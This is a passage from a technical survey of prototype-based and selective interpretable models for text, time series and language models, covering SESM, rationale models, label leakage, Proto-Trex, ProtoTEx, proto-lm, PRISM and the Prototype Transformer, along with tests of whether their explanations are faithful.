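Some of the errors come from how ProtoSiTex divides text. "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls" should have labels for both the room and the location. It contains no comma, so it remains one phrase with one nearest prototype, and the model assigns only the room label. Other errors come from the encoder. For example, the model classifies "i love ur angry comments" as anger, although the writer is being affectionate.

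Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" because its explanations use prototypes but its attention, embeddings and summation are not transparent. The attention step makes the explanation harder to follow than the assignment of phrases to prototypes suggests. For each prototype, the model computes a weighted mixture of all the phrases in the document, and further layers turn that mixture into the prototype's label scores. The same prototype can therefore support "food" in one review and "location" in another, and a phrase can affect the scores of prototypes to which it doesn't belong. In ProSeNet, by contrast, a prototype's weights are the same for every input.

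The displayed prototype is also further from the classifier's computation. Nareti and colleagues collect the training phrases closest to a prototype and have Gemini, Google's language model, summarise what they have in common, instead of projecting the prototype onto a real phrase. The summary is easy to read, but the classifier never uses it, and a reader can't tell whether the similarity Gemini describes is the reason the encoder placed those phrases close together.

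## Selecting parts of the input before encoding them

The segment and sentence models split an input by a fixed rule, such as into windows of 30 readings or at full stops. Zhang and colleagues' Self-Explaining Selective Model (SESM) instead uses a network to select several small sets of elements from the raw sequence. It encodes each set, called a prototypical part, separately, so that the elements left out can't mix into the embedding. The elements in a part needn't be neighbours, unlike those in SCNpro's segments. From "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", one part might be "pizza good" and another "service extremely slow".

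### From masks to a weighted sum

SESM has H selectors, or heads. Each head outputs a mask, which is a row of zeros and ones with one entry per element. The mask for "pizza good" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A head computes its mask from the queries and keys of self-attention:

s = Gumbel-Sigmoid(QKᵀW/√d).

QKᵀ holds a number for every pair of elements, and the learned column W, with one weight per position, reduces these to a single score per element. Multiplying K by W first gives the same result and makes the score for element i easier to read:

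aᵢ = qᵢ · (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + w_N k_N)/√d.

The bracket is a summary of the whole sequence. A head therefore compares each element with that summary to decide whether to keep it.

Thresholding the scores at zero would give a clean mask but would be as hard to train as ProtoryNet's choice of the nearest prototype. Gumbel-Sigmoid adds random noise to the score and passes the result through a steep sigmoid. An element with a score of 1.2 falls on the "keep" side in about 77% of draws. Because the sigmoid is smooth, gradient descent can still adjust the score.

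An encoder then processes each masked copy of the input separately:

c_h = Enc(X ⊗ s_h).

Any sequence encoder will do. Meanwhile, a second network, made of convolutional layers, reads the entire input and outputs one positive weight p_h per head. The model's representation of the input is

SESM(X) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_H c_H,

and a final network turns this vector into class probabilities.

ProSeNet adds up similarity scores within each class's logit, whereas SESM adds up vectors. If the final network is a single linear layer, each piece still makes an exact contribution to each logit. But for the sentence pairs in SNLI, the final network multiplies the two sentences' vectors and has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so each logit is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the pieces.

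SESM also has no stored prototypes. To explain what a head responds to, the developer collects pieces that the head selected from training examples and shows them next to the piece it selected from the new input. Unlike in ProSeNet, this comparison is added after the prediction and plays no part in computing it.

### A lukewarm restaurant review

One of the paper's examples is a three-star review that calls the atmosphere friendly and the food "ok", with "nothing fancy or delectable". SESM correctly predicts three stars and shows two pieces of the text. One, with a weight of 0.83, would lead to three stars by itself, and the other, with a weight of 0.16, would lead to five. ProSeNet explains the same review with two other lukewarm reviews, so its explanation doesn't show that part of the text points to a better rating.

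The paper doesn't give the logits, but invented ones show how the weights work. Suppose the first piece is worth 4 for three stars and 1 for five stars, and the second is worth 1 and 5. With a linear final layer, the totals are

three stars: 0.83 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.48
five stars: 0.83 × 1 + 0.16 × 5 = 1.63

and three stars wins. If the two weights changed places, the totals would be 1.47 and 4.31, and the same two pieces would produce a five-star prediction. A reader can see both pieces and both weights, but not why the second network gave the first piece five times as much weight.

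### Three penalties

Training minimises the classification error plus three penalties, each with a strength that the developer chooses. The diversity penalty keeps the heads from selecting the same elements:

L_d = Σ_{i<j} max(0, 2 − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²).

For masks of zeros and ones, the squared distance between two masks is the number of positions where they differ. The penalty is therefore zero once they differ in two positions, so two ten-word pieces could share nine words without being penalized. The penalty also ignores what the words mean, so two heads can select different words that express the same complaint.

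The locality penalty adds up the share of the input that each head selects:

L_l = Σ_h (number of elements that head h selects)/N.

Zhang and colleagues added it because some heads occasionally selected the whole sequence while the others selected nothing. The explanation would then be the entire input. The diversity penalty doesn't stop this when there are two heads, because a full mask and an empty one differ everywhere. For the eight-word pizza review, the penalties would be:

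| What the two heads select | Diversity | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| All eight words and none | 0 | 1 |
| Four words each, no overlap | 0 | 1 |
| The same four words | 2 | 1 |
| "pizza good" and "service extremely slow" | 0 | 0.625 |

The locality penalty depends only on the total number of selected elements, so it doesn't favour an even split over the all-and-none solution. It works indirectly, because a head that has selected everything can usually drop words like "is" without hurting accuracy, which lowers the penalty.

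The stability penalty is meant to give each head a consistent theme. It compares the pieces that the same head selects from different inputs in a training batch:

L_s = Σ_h Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(c_h(Xᵢ), c_h(Xⱼ))].

This penalty ignores the labels, so it pulls together the embeddings of pieces from normal and premature heartbeats. If it reached zero, each head's embedding would point in the same direction for every input, and only the embeddings' lengths and the weights p_h could distinguish the classes. The classification error discourages this, but a strong stability penalty would shift the decision from the pieces to the network that sets the weights. The heads specialise to some extent. On the heartbeat data, the pieces from head 3 mostly indicate atrial premature beats, and those from head 6 mostly indicate premature ventricular beats.

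### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs.

| Data | SESM | ProSeNet | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| PDB proteins | 52.6% | 48.9% | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Yelp, two classes | 94.9% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| Yelp, five classes | 69.5% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 80.3% | 74.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% |

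SESM's largest gain over ProSeNet was 6.2 points, on SNLI. On the two-class Yelp reviews, it was the least accurate of the models tested. When training gave the rare heartbeat classes more weight, SESM's accuracy rose to 98.7% and its average recall from 89.3% to 92.1%. The other models trained without class weights, so the 98.7% isn't directly comparable with their results. Eight heads worked best for heartbeats and 16 for proteins. Extra heads tended to duplicate existing ones.

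SESM's accuracy is close to the plain CNN's on most tasks. But the network that sets SESM's weights is also a CNN that reads the whole input, so the table can't show how much of the accuracy comes from the selected pieces and how much from that network. However, deleting the top pieces changes SESM's predictions more than deleting the top prototypes changes ProSeNet's.

### Phrases from a parser

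A developer can also use grammar to split text into pieces. A constituency parser breaks a sentence into nested phrases, such as "the good soup" inside "ate the good soup". *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses every phrase in this tree as a possible unit of explanation. Heartbeats and proteins have no grammar of this kind, so the method works only for language. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to SNLI's sentence pairs, accuracy was 72.8%.

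SelfExplain does things in the opposite order from SESM. A pretrained transformer first reads the whole sentence, and each phrase's vector is the average of the final-layer vectors of its words:

u_j = (1/length) Σ hᵢ, over the words in phrase j.

Self-attention has already mixed the words by then, so the phrases look separate on the page but their embeddings aren't.

The model predicts the label only from u_S, a vector for the whole sentence. One layer subtracts u_S from each phrase's vector, computes class probabilities from the difference, and scores the phrase by how far the predicted class's probability falls below its value for the full sentence. If that probability is 0.95 for the full sentence and 0.60 for the difference, the phrase's relevance is 0.35. Another layer retrieves the training phrases closest to u_S. Training both layers to predict the label ties them to the task, but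 the model doesn't use their outputs to make its prediction.

The model doesn't lose accuracy. On one set of film-review sentences, its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.6% with one transformer and from 94.8% to 95.1% with another. Fourteen computer science students also judged the explanations more adequate and easier to understand than those of two post-hoc methods. But some explanations are odd. One review calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but heart-warming. The model rates it as positive, yet lists "corny, schmaltzy" among the most relevant phrases.

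Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a new classifier to predict the sentiment from the explanations alone. It was 84% accurate with the phrases from the sentence, 90% with the full sentence and 93% with the phrases retrieved from the training data. They suggest that the retrieved phrases help to clarify the sentence. A simpler possibility is that these phrases do better than the full sentence because they reveal the first model's prediction. The retrieval starts from u_S, which has already determined that prediction. For a sentence that the model classifies as negative, it retrieves phrases such as "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", and the new classifier only has to detect their negative tone.

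### Rationales, an older form of selection

SESM's masks have a predecessor in text classification. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a two-part model in 2016. A selector marks some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. As the benchmark *ERASER* (2019) describes the method, the predictor accepts only the words that the mask leaves uncovered. The two parts usually train together to maximise accuracy, with penalties that keep the rationale short and unbroken. A common form of the penalties is

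λ₁ |share of words selected − target share| + λ₂ Σ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|,

where Mₜ is the mask entry for word t. The second term counts how often the mask switches on or off. SESM has nothing like it, so its pieces can be scattered. A head could pick "food good" from "the food was not good" and leave out the word that matters most.

SESM differs from a rationale model mainly in that it uses several masks, separately encodes the piece each mask selects, and weights the pieces. Two other text models tie each piece to a concept. EDUCE (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) searches for a short run of consecutive words for each learned concept and passes on only whether the concept is present. ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu) links each span it extracts to a learned prototype.

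Elements that the selector leaves out can still affect the predictor's answer, because the selector reads the whole input and the predictor receives information about which elements were chosen. The argument for all these methods is that left-out elements can't affect the answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that SESM "eliminates discrepancies" between hidden vectors and the original sequence.

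### What the choice of a piece gives away

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They trained an existing selector and predictor together, letting the selector reveal only one pixel per image. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel is not enough to identify a digit, but the selector had classified the digit from the full image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

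To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network without the selector's choices, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Given the same single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits. The test is harsh because the network's training images hardly ever had so few pixels left, but that can't account for the original 96.0%.

They also proved that if the input fully determines the class and has at least as many elements as there are classes, this kind of training will favour selecting at most one element. A heartbeat has 187 readings and there are only five classes, so there are more than enough positions for the position of the selected reading to encode the class.

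Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example that needs no neural network. Two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their sum. The selector follows this scheme:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the predictor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

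The predictor is always right, although it never receives both features. For example, x₁ = 1 is consistent with a sum of 1 or 2, but the selector passes x₁ to the predictor only when the sum is 2.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected values. A single case where changing an unselected element changes the probability of the selection is therefore enough to show a leak.

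SESM's formula fails this test in general. The score for "good" in the pizza review includes the key of every word, including "slow". Replacing "slow" with "fast" changes the summary in the bracket and therefore the chance of selecting "pizza good", even though neither "slow" nor "fast" appears in that piece. The masked input the encoder receives may then contain information about the missing word.

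The weights can also leak information about the full input, because they come from a network that reads all of it and they reach the final prediction without passing through any mask. Even if the masks leaked nothing, eight weights could easily encode which of five heartbeat types the network had detected.

A developer could test both routes by trying to predict SESM's answer from the masks alone and from the weights alone. They could also fix the weights at constant values and measure how far accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues report none of these tests, so how much SESM leaks is unknown.

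In heartbeat data, some excluded readings may also enter a piece directly. SESM uses a filter to produce units of ten readings each. If the filter moves one reading at a time, neighbouring units share nine readings, so dropping one unit still leaves nine of its readings in the next.

However, some dependence on context is useful and might have prevented ProtoryNet's "Unbelievable!" mistake. Such dependence still counts as a leak under the test of Oosterhuis and colleagues, just as a secret code does.

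### Evidence from text models

To measure how much trained rationale models leak, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tried to predict the models' decisions from the mask alone, without any words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, they succeeded 69.1% of the time on film reviews (50% by guessing) and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four topics (25% by guessing). For a model whose selector and predictor were trained separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. Separate training reduced leakage on most datasets, but not all.

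As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, these results don't prove that the predictor uses the mask as a signal. A mask could be informative for harmless reasons, for instance if the verdict tends to come at the end of negative reviews.

A predictor can also learn meaningless patterns from words that weren't selected to help it. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a selector pick about 10% of the words in beer reviews without regard to what would help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which suggests memorisation. During joint training, that accuracy could still reinforce poor selections,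 because the selector learns from the predictor's success. In one of the paper's examples, a trained selector picked only a full stop as the rationale for a positive review.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that first classifies the whole text and then passes on the text's three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the result. A reader would find those words a convincing rationale, but they would hide the fact that the selector had already made the decision. SESM could choose its pieces and weights in the same way.

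Zheng and colleagues also replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, about 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. When graduate students tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, they got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

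### Blocking the leak

Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor only on random selections, so that it cannot learn the selector's code. On the digits, accuracy was 93.8%, and the independent network still reached 86.7% on the selected pixels. Two radiologists ranked the resulting explanations for 50 chest X-rays well above those of three jointly trained models. This training is difficult because the predictor must handle every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each additional element.

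Oosterhuis and colleagues instead reveal the input in stages. Each decision about what to reveal next, or whether to stop, depends only on what is already visible, and the selector can't hide a part again once it has revealed it. They prove that this procedure leaks no information. But the first choice can't depend on the input. For a heartbeat, the model would have to start at the same place, or at a random one, whatever the trace looked like.

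Liu and colleagues keep joint training and add an attacker, which searches each text for a fragment that makes the predictor give the wrong answer, such as a full stop in a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative. With about 10% of the words selected, the F1 score for agreement between the rationales and the words people had marked rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on reviews of a beer's appearance. This training makes particular codes less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain.

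*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces part of the problem to the usual practice of replacing hidden values with zero. In its example, temperature determines which drinks matter for a café's profit. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a zero means "warm". Temperature then seems unimportant on those days, even though the model depends on it.

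Their model fills the gap with a random value from the data:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x is the true value, x̂ the random one and m a number from 0 to 1. The predictor can't easily tell a replaced value from a real one. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, including those with highly correlated features. Heartbeats could be harder, because a random voltage in the middle of a smooth curve would stand out. The method also gives up the strict exclusion that makes SESM attractive, since an element with m = 0.1 still has some influence.

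### Newer models for time series

*INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) applies hard selection to whole segments of a time series. A standard algorithm first cuts the series where its statistical behaviour changes. The selector then keeps or rejects each segment based on that segment alone, and the model sets the rejected segments to zero. Average accuracy across 128 datasets was 84.1%, compared with 78.2% for the best of six rival methods based on shapelets.

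Judging the segments separately prevents the selection of one segment from depending on the content of another, which SESM's formula allows. But a gap can still be informative. If the selector learned to reject every segment with a tall spike, the predictor could infer a spike from a row of zeros. Whether the selector rejects a segment depends on that segment's own hidden values, so the model still fails the test of Oosterhuis and colleagues. The explanations aren't especially short either, since the model selects an average of 2.4 segments that together cover 49% of the series.

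Lee and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when prototypes replace the selected segments, which the SESM paper did not. They grouped the segments into clusters and replaced each segment with the centre of its cluster, which serves as a prototype. On 18 of the datasets, accuracy was 86.8% with the original segments and 81.5% with the prototypes. The prototypes therefore preserve most of what the predictor needs, but not all of it.

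In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep every stretch of the series and make each class's logit an exact sum of the stretches' contributions. They point out that such a model can still rely on background noise, in which case the contributions accurately show that reliance. A change elsewhere in the series can also alter a stretch's contribution, because each stretch's vector includes a measure of how well the stretch matches the average of the whole series.

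## Prototypes in transformers and language models

Developers now usually adapt a transformer already trained on a large body of text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, as ProtoSiTex does, rather than train a text encoder from scratch. Transformers have no step-by-step recurrence, but each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers still mixes every word's vector with its context. Pretraining adds another difficulty because the explanation shows only prototypes from the task's own training data, not the other text from which the encoder learned much of what it treats as similar.

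### A prototype layer on a finished encoder

Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups put a prototype layer on top of a pretrained transformer. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced Proto-Trex. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presented a detector for propaganda in news articles, and *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) covered a wider range of language tasks.

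| Model | What it compares | Prototypes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Trex, sentence version | One vector per text | 10 | The training text the prototype was moved to |
| Proto-Trex, word version | Small groups of word vectors | 10 | The nearest words in the training data |
| ProtoTEx | The encoded sentence as a whole | 20 | The nearest training sentences |
| proto-lm | A weighted average of a text's word vectors | Up to 1,400 | The nearest training text of the same class |

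The word version of Proto-Trex can match a few words instead of a whole review, which seems more precise. But the word vectors come from the transformer's last layer, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the context stored in them "cannot be visualized easily". They also found projection unsuitable for these vectors, so the word version computes with its original prototypes and shows only their nearest neighbours. The sentence version uses projection and loses more accuracy. Each cell below gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on the same language model, followed by that of Proto-Trex.

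| Version and language model | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, SBERT | 94.9% → 93.6% | 84.6% → 80.1% | 84.4% → 73.2% |
| Sentence, CLIP | 93.8% → 87.2% | 75.5% → 63.5% | 80.8% → 67.8% |
| Word, BERT | 89.4% → 92.1% | 61.5% → 75.5% | 76.9% → 79.4% |
| Word, GPT-2 | 93.8% → 95.3% | 87.1% → 84.6% | 81.6% → 84.1% |

Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of the loss to projection, but the two versions use different language models, so the table can't show how large that part is.

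The prototype that adds the most to the score doesn't have to resemble the input. For "I really like the good food and kind service here", the top prototype is a review about great friends and a hidden gem in Mandalay, which mentions neither food nor service. Its similarity to the input is 0.52, the lowest of the four prototypes shown, but its weight is 8.07, so it adds 4.20 to the score. A review that praises both the food and the service has a similarity of 0.84 but adds only 2.55.

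Friedrich and colleagues also removed the top prototype for each film review. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% with SBERT and from 84.6% to 49.9% with GPT-2, so the prototypes clearly affect the output. However, removing the strongest of only ten prototypes is likely to lower accuracy, and the test doesn't examine whether the displayed text resembles the input. Another result suggests that the similarities depend mostly on the label. Proto-Trex lets users make a prototype more like a chosen sentence, up to a set similarity. With "They offer a bad service" as the target and a similarity setting of 0.5, the prototype stayed the same, because any two clearly negative prototypes were already more similar than that.

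### Explaining the absence of something

Propaganda detection is awkward for a prototype model because ordinary sentences have nothing in common except their lack of propaganda. ProtoTEx therefore has 19 prototypes for propaganda and one for everything else. Its macro-F1 score, which weights both classes equally, was 0.75, the same as that of BART-large, the transformer it uses as its encoder. A simpler version without the non-propaganda prototype scored 0.62, but it also lacked the final model's training schedule.

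Normalising the distances to the prototypes raised the final model's score from 0.69 to 0.75 and made its explanations more varied. Das and colleagues looked up the five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes. These 100 results included 88 different sentences with normalisation, but only 17 without it.

In one example, the input describes a scandal that has set off a "feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths. ProtoTEx correctly labels it propaganda and retrieves one sentence that calls an investigation a "witch hunt", one that casts doubt on the FBI, and one about a "Muslim spy ring". The dataset labels the "witch hunt" and "spy ring" sentences as name-calling and the FBI sentence as doubt, but ProtoTEx doesn't show which words made any of them similar to the input.

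Das and colleagues tested whether such examples help people recognise propaganda. Participants were right 59% of the time without help and 44% when they saw five random sentences. When they saw the model's prediction and its five examples, they were right 84% of the time if the model was right and 26% if it was wrong. The explanations apparently led people to follow the model without helping them notice its mistakes.

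### When the prototypes carry everything

Proto-lm is nearly as accurate as the language models it is built on. With RoBERTa-large, it reached 96.5% on short film reviews and 90.1% on a task like SNLI, compared with 96.4% and 90.2% without prototypes. Xie and colleagues conclude that interpretability needn't reduce performance.

However, the number of prototypes weakens this conclusion. Accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000 prototypes and then levelled off. Xie and colleagues connect this to the size of RoBERTa-large's output, which has 1,024 dimensions, and geometry supports the connection. If 1,025 prototypes don't all lie in one hyperplane, the distances from a point to each of them determine that point exactly. With about 1,000 prototypes, the similarity scores can therefore give the classifier nearly everything in the embedding, in different coordinates. That is also too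 many prototypes for a person to read.

Xie and colleagues also asked online workers to predict the model's answers from the five closest prototypes. The workers predicted correctly for 90.0% of the short film reviews, compared with 87.3% for workers who saw word highlights from LIME, a common post-hoc method. Three workers judged each of 50 reviews, so the difference is about four answers. The model is also right on about 97% of these reviews, so a worker who judged the sentiment well would usually match it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that proto-lm cannot be more interpretable than the language model it is built on.

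### From classifying text to generating it

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, applied the idea to models that generate text. Their model, PRISM, takes the transformer's final vector z at each position and finds the prototypes that point in the most similar directions. In most of their small experiments, it keeps 16 out of 1,024. It then writes the vector as

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₁₆p₁₆ + r,

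where each a is a similarity and r is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. A matrix W turns z into a logit for every word in the vocabulary, so prototype i contributes aᵢWpᵢ. One children's story says that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little" and stops there. One prototype mainly supports "bit", another supports "help", "work" and "fix", and a third supports "love" and "care".

The logits always add up to Wz exactly, even if the prototypes are random vectors, although r would then be large. The explanation is therefore informative only if r is small and the prototypes have a recognisable meaning.

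On children's stories, r was small enough. The model's cross-entropy was 1.25, and it rose by 0.64 without r and by 8.08 without the prototypes. The meaning of the prototypes depended on two clustering terms much like those in ProSeNet. Without these terms, a score for how closely the prototypes match real word vectors fell from 0.99 to 0.18, although the cross-entropy barely changed. At a point where the story continued with "cake", the strongest prototype favoured "cake" and "pastry" with the clustering terms, but "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without them.

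Ley and colleagues also tried adding PRISM's prototypes to a finished language model, as the three earlier groups had done. They trained the prototypes, the output layer and sometimes a small adapter, but the score for matching real word vectors never rose above 0.47. Good prototypes apparently require training the layers below too. Those layers are still ordinary transformer layers, so PRISM explains only the last step, from the final vector to the next word. Ley and colleagues suggest applying the clustering terms to intermediate layers in future work.

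### Prototypes inside every layer

The model in *Prototype Transformer*, called ProtoT, replaces self-attention throughout the network. Words don't exchange information directly. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that stores information from earlier words. For every word, a layer does the following:

1. It compares the word's vector with all 32 prototypes and uses a softmax to divide the word among the channels. One channel might receive a share of 0.9 and the others almost nothing.
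2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier words have sent it. A word's weight is its share multiplied by βᵈ, where d is how many words ago it appeared and β is the channel's decay factor.
3. A second comparison with the prototypes determines how much the current word takes from each channel.
4. The layer adds the result to the word's vector and passes it through an ordinary feed-forward network.

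Suppose a channel has a β of 0.5 and has received the values 4 and 2 from two words, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. When the third word arrives, the first two have weights of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the average is about 3.64. With equal shares, the average would be 2.67, which shows that the prototype's match can outweigh recency.

Unlike the prototypes in a model like ProSeNet, these are not tied to real examples during training, and they direct information instead of adding to a class's score. People look for example sentences only after training.

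### Cost and quality

Self-attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of 2,048 tokens requires about 2.1 million. ProtoT compares each token with 32 prototypes twice, which makes about 131,000 comparisons for the same text, and doubling the length only doubles that number. To generate the next token, it can update the channels' running averages without reprocessing the earlier text.

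In practice, ProtoT is faster only on very long texts. At 2,048 tokens, a standard transformer modeled on Meta's LLaMA processed 100 texts per second, while ProtoT processed 39. They were about equal at 32,768 tokens, and ProtoT was three times as fast at 131,072. But none of the models in the quality comparisons were trained on sequences longer than 2,048 tokens, so the speed test doesn't show how well ProtoT would use such long texts.

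The paper compares ProtoT with the LLaMA-style transformer, Mamba and DeltaNet. Like ProtoT, Mamba and DeltaNet use computation that grows linearly with sequence length. In each comparison, all four models had the same width and number of layers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and higher scores are better.

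| Model | Small model, 256 tokens | Small model, 2,048 tokens | Larger model, 512 tokens | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 78.7 | 63.6 | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 86.0 | 69.5 | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| ProtoT | 90.5 | 81.9 | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 90.4 | 68.9 | 31.5 | 64.5 |

Of the four models, ProtoT gains the least from longer texts, probably because all information from earlier words has to pass through 32 channels to reach a later word. Doubling the width of its vectors lowered its perplexity at 2,048 tokens to 73.0, which was still the worst of the four.

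### An early prototype and a late one

To name a prototype, the researchers found the ten text excerpts that contributed the most to its channel and picked out the words with the largest shares. They gave both to GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, which named the main theme, counted how many excerpts fitted it, and rated from 1 to 10 how distinct it was from other themes.

Prototype 21 in the first layer got the label "negative contractions". All ten excerpts contain one, such as "don't", "isn't" or "couldn't", and the pieces of those contractions are among the top words. This label is unusually easy to check because the first layer compares prototypes with word vectors that haven't yet mixed with any context. A given token therefore sends the same share to this channel in every sentence, and a developer could list the shares for all 16,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The list would also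 show the label's limits, since in lower-case text like the paper's examples, the name "don" would score the same as the first part of "don't".

Prototype 14 in the tenth of the twelve layers has an equally clear label, "temporal expressions". All ten excerpts fit, and GPT-5.1 rated it 9 out of 10. The top words in one excerpt are "from july 4, 1941 to", but in another they include "presidential", "states" and "in". By this layer, the share that "in" sends can depend on everything before it, so a list of tokens would no longer describe the prototype, and a reader has to work out from the ten excerpts which uses of "in" count.

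A channel can still depend on much earlier text even when it decays quickly. One prototype in the ninth layer has a half-life of 0.14 tokens, so almost everything in its channel comes from the previous word. But that word's vector has already passed through eight layers and may contain information from all the text before it.

*Prototype Transformer* does not report that later prototypes are harder to name, and its histograms can't settle the question because they combine ratings from all layers. In its other measurements, each word's shares become more concentrated on a few channels in later layers, while the word's identity predicts those shares less well. The paper describes early prototypes as more superficial and later ones as more abstract. These findings fit only part of the argument that depth weakens prototype explanations. A late prototype can have a simple name, but it is harder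 to check what the model is responding to.

### How far to trust the labels

Prototype 7 in the sixth layer has the label "educational or expository texts". Its excerpts include facts about St Patrick's Day, a Bible lesson and research on maple trees, and GPT-5.1 rated it 4 out of 10. The label is even less informative than the rating suggests, because it would fit most of the training data, which consist of web pages selected for being educational.

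The procedure may also be too lenient. The same language model names the theme and rates it using the same ten excerpts, and its instructions count any shared property as a theme, even punctuation. The researchers also scored 384 random sets of ten sentences to see what ratings the procedure gives without a learned pattern. This baseline helps in judging the average rating, but a particular label could still be wrong. A stricter test would use the label to predict which new sentences activate the prototype.

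The researchers tested some prototypes by replacing them with random numbers. Replacing a prototype that responds to words such as "women" and "girls" lowered the probability of "women" as the next word by 17.8%, from 3.2% to about 2.6%, in the sentence that activated the prototype most. In four other sentences, the probability changed by between −3.0% and +1.8%. Replacing an unrelated prototype changed it by less than 1% in all five sentences. The first prototype therefore has a specific effect, but mainly in the sentence the researchers had used to find it.

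Another experiment shows that a prototype's label can be misleading about what the prototype does. The researchers trained the model three times from different random starting points and found a prototype for COVID-19 each time. In the third model, replacing this prototype raised the probability of "COVID" in 12 of 16 test sentences, by 23% in one. The label describes which words send information to the channel, but not whether the model uses that information to make "COVID" more or less likely.

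### Small models and frontier models

The larger ProtoT has about 40 million parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and was trained on 235 million tokens of text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has roughly 10,000 times as many parameters (405 billion) and was trained on roughly 60,000 times as much text (about 15 trillion tokens).

ProtoT's perplexity was 15.0% worse than the LLaMA-style model's at the smaller size and 14.3% worse at the larger one. The researchers take this as a sign that ProtoT scales well, but results from two such small sizes can't show whether the trend would hold at frontier scale. The larger ProtoT has 384 prototypes in total. A frontier model would have to distinguish far more concepts, so it would need either many more channels or channels that each carry several unrelated concepts. Sharing channels in this way would make the labels less reliable.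 The experiments also don't cover extended reasoning or agentic work, which people now use frontier models for.

PRISM provides evidence at a larger scale, with up to 1.6 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. Its average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable models without prototypes. But the remainder r can carry whatever PRISM's prototypes miss, so good accuracy at this scale doesn't show that the prototypes still explain most of the prediction. ProtoT has no such remainder for information from earlier words, all of which has to pass through its channels, so its accuracy is a stricter test of whether prototypes are enough. However, the ProtoT models tested so far are very small.

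## Testing whether the explanations are faithful and understood

Faithfulness and understanding need separate tests. An explanation can describe a model's computation exactly and still leave a cardiologist unable to predict the model's output for the next heartbeat. It can also convince the cardiologist while leaving out what determined the output. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model or its input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They test understanding by giving people the explanation and a task that is hard to do without it.

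### Deleting the strongest reasons

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Earlier researchers had used it for explanations that rank words. They deleted the top-ranked words and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Zhang and colleagues deleted prototypes instead or, in their own model SESM, the pieces it selects from the input. The formula is

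AOPC = average over inputs of [1/(H − 1)] Σₕ [f(x) − f(x without its top h units)],

where f is the probability of the class predicted for the full input, H is the number of units (prototypes or pieces), and h runs from 1 to H − 1.

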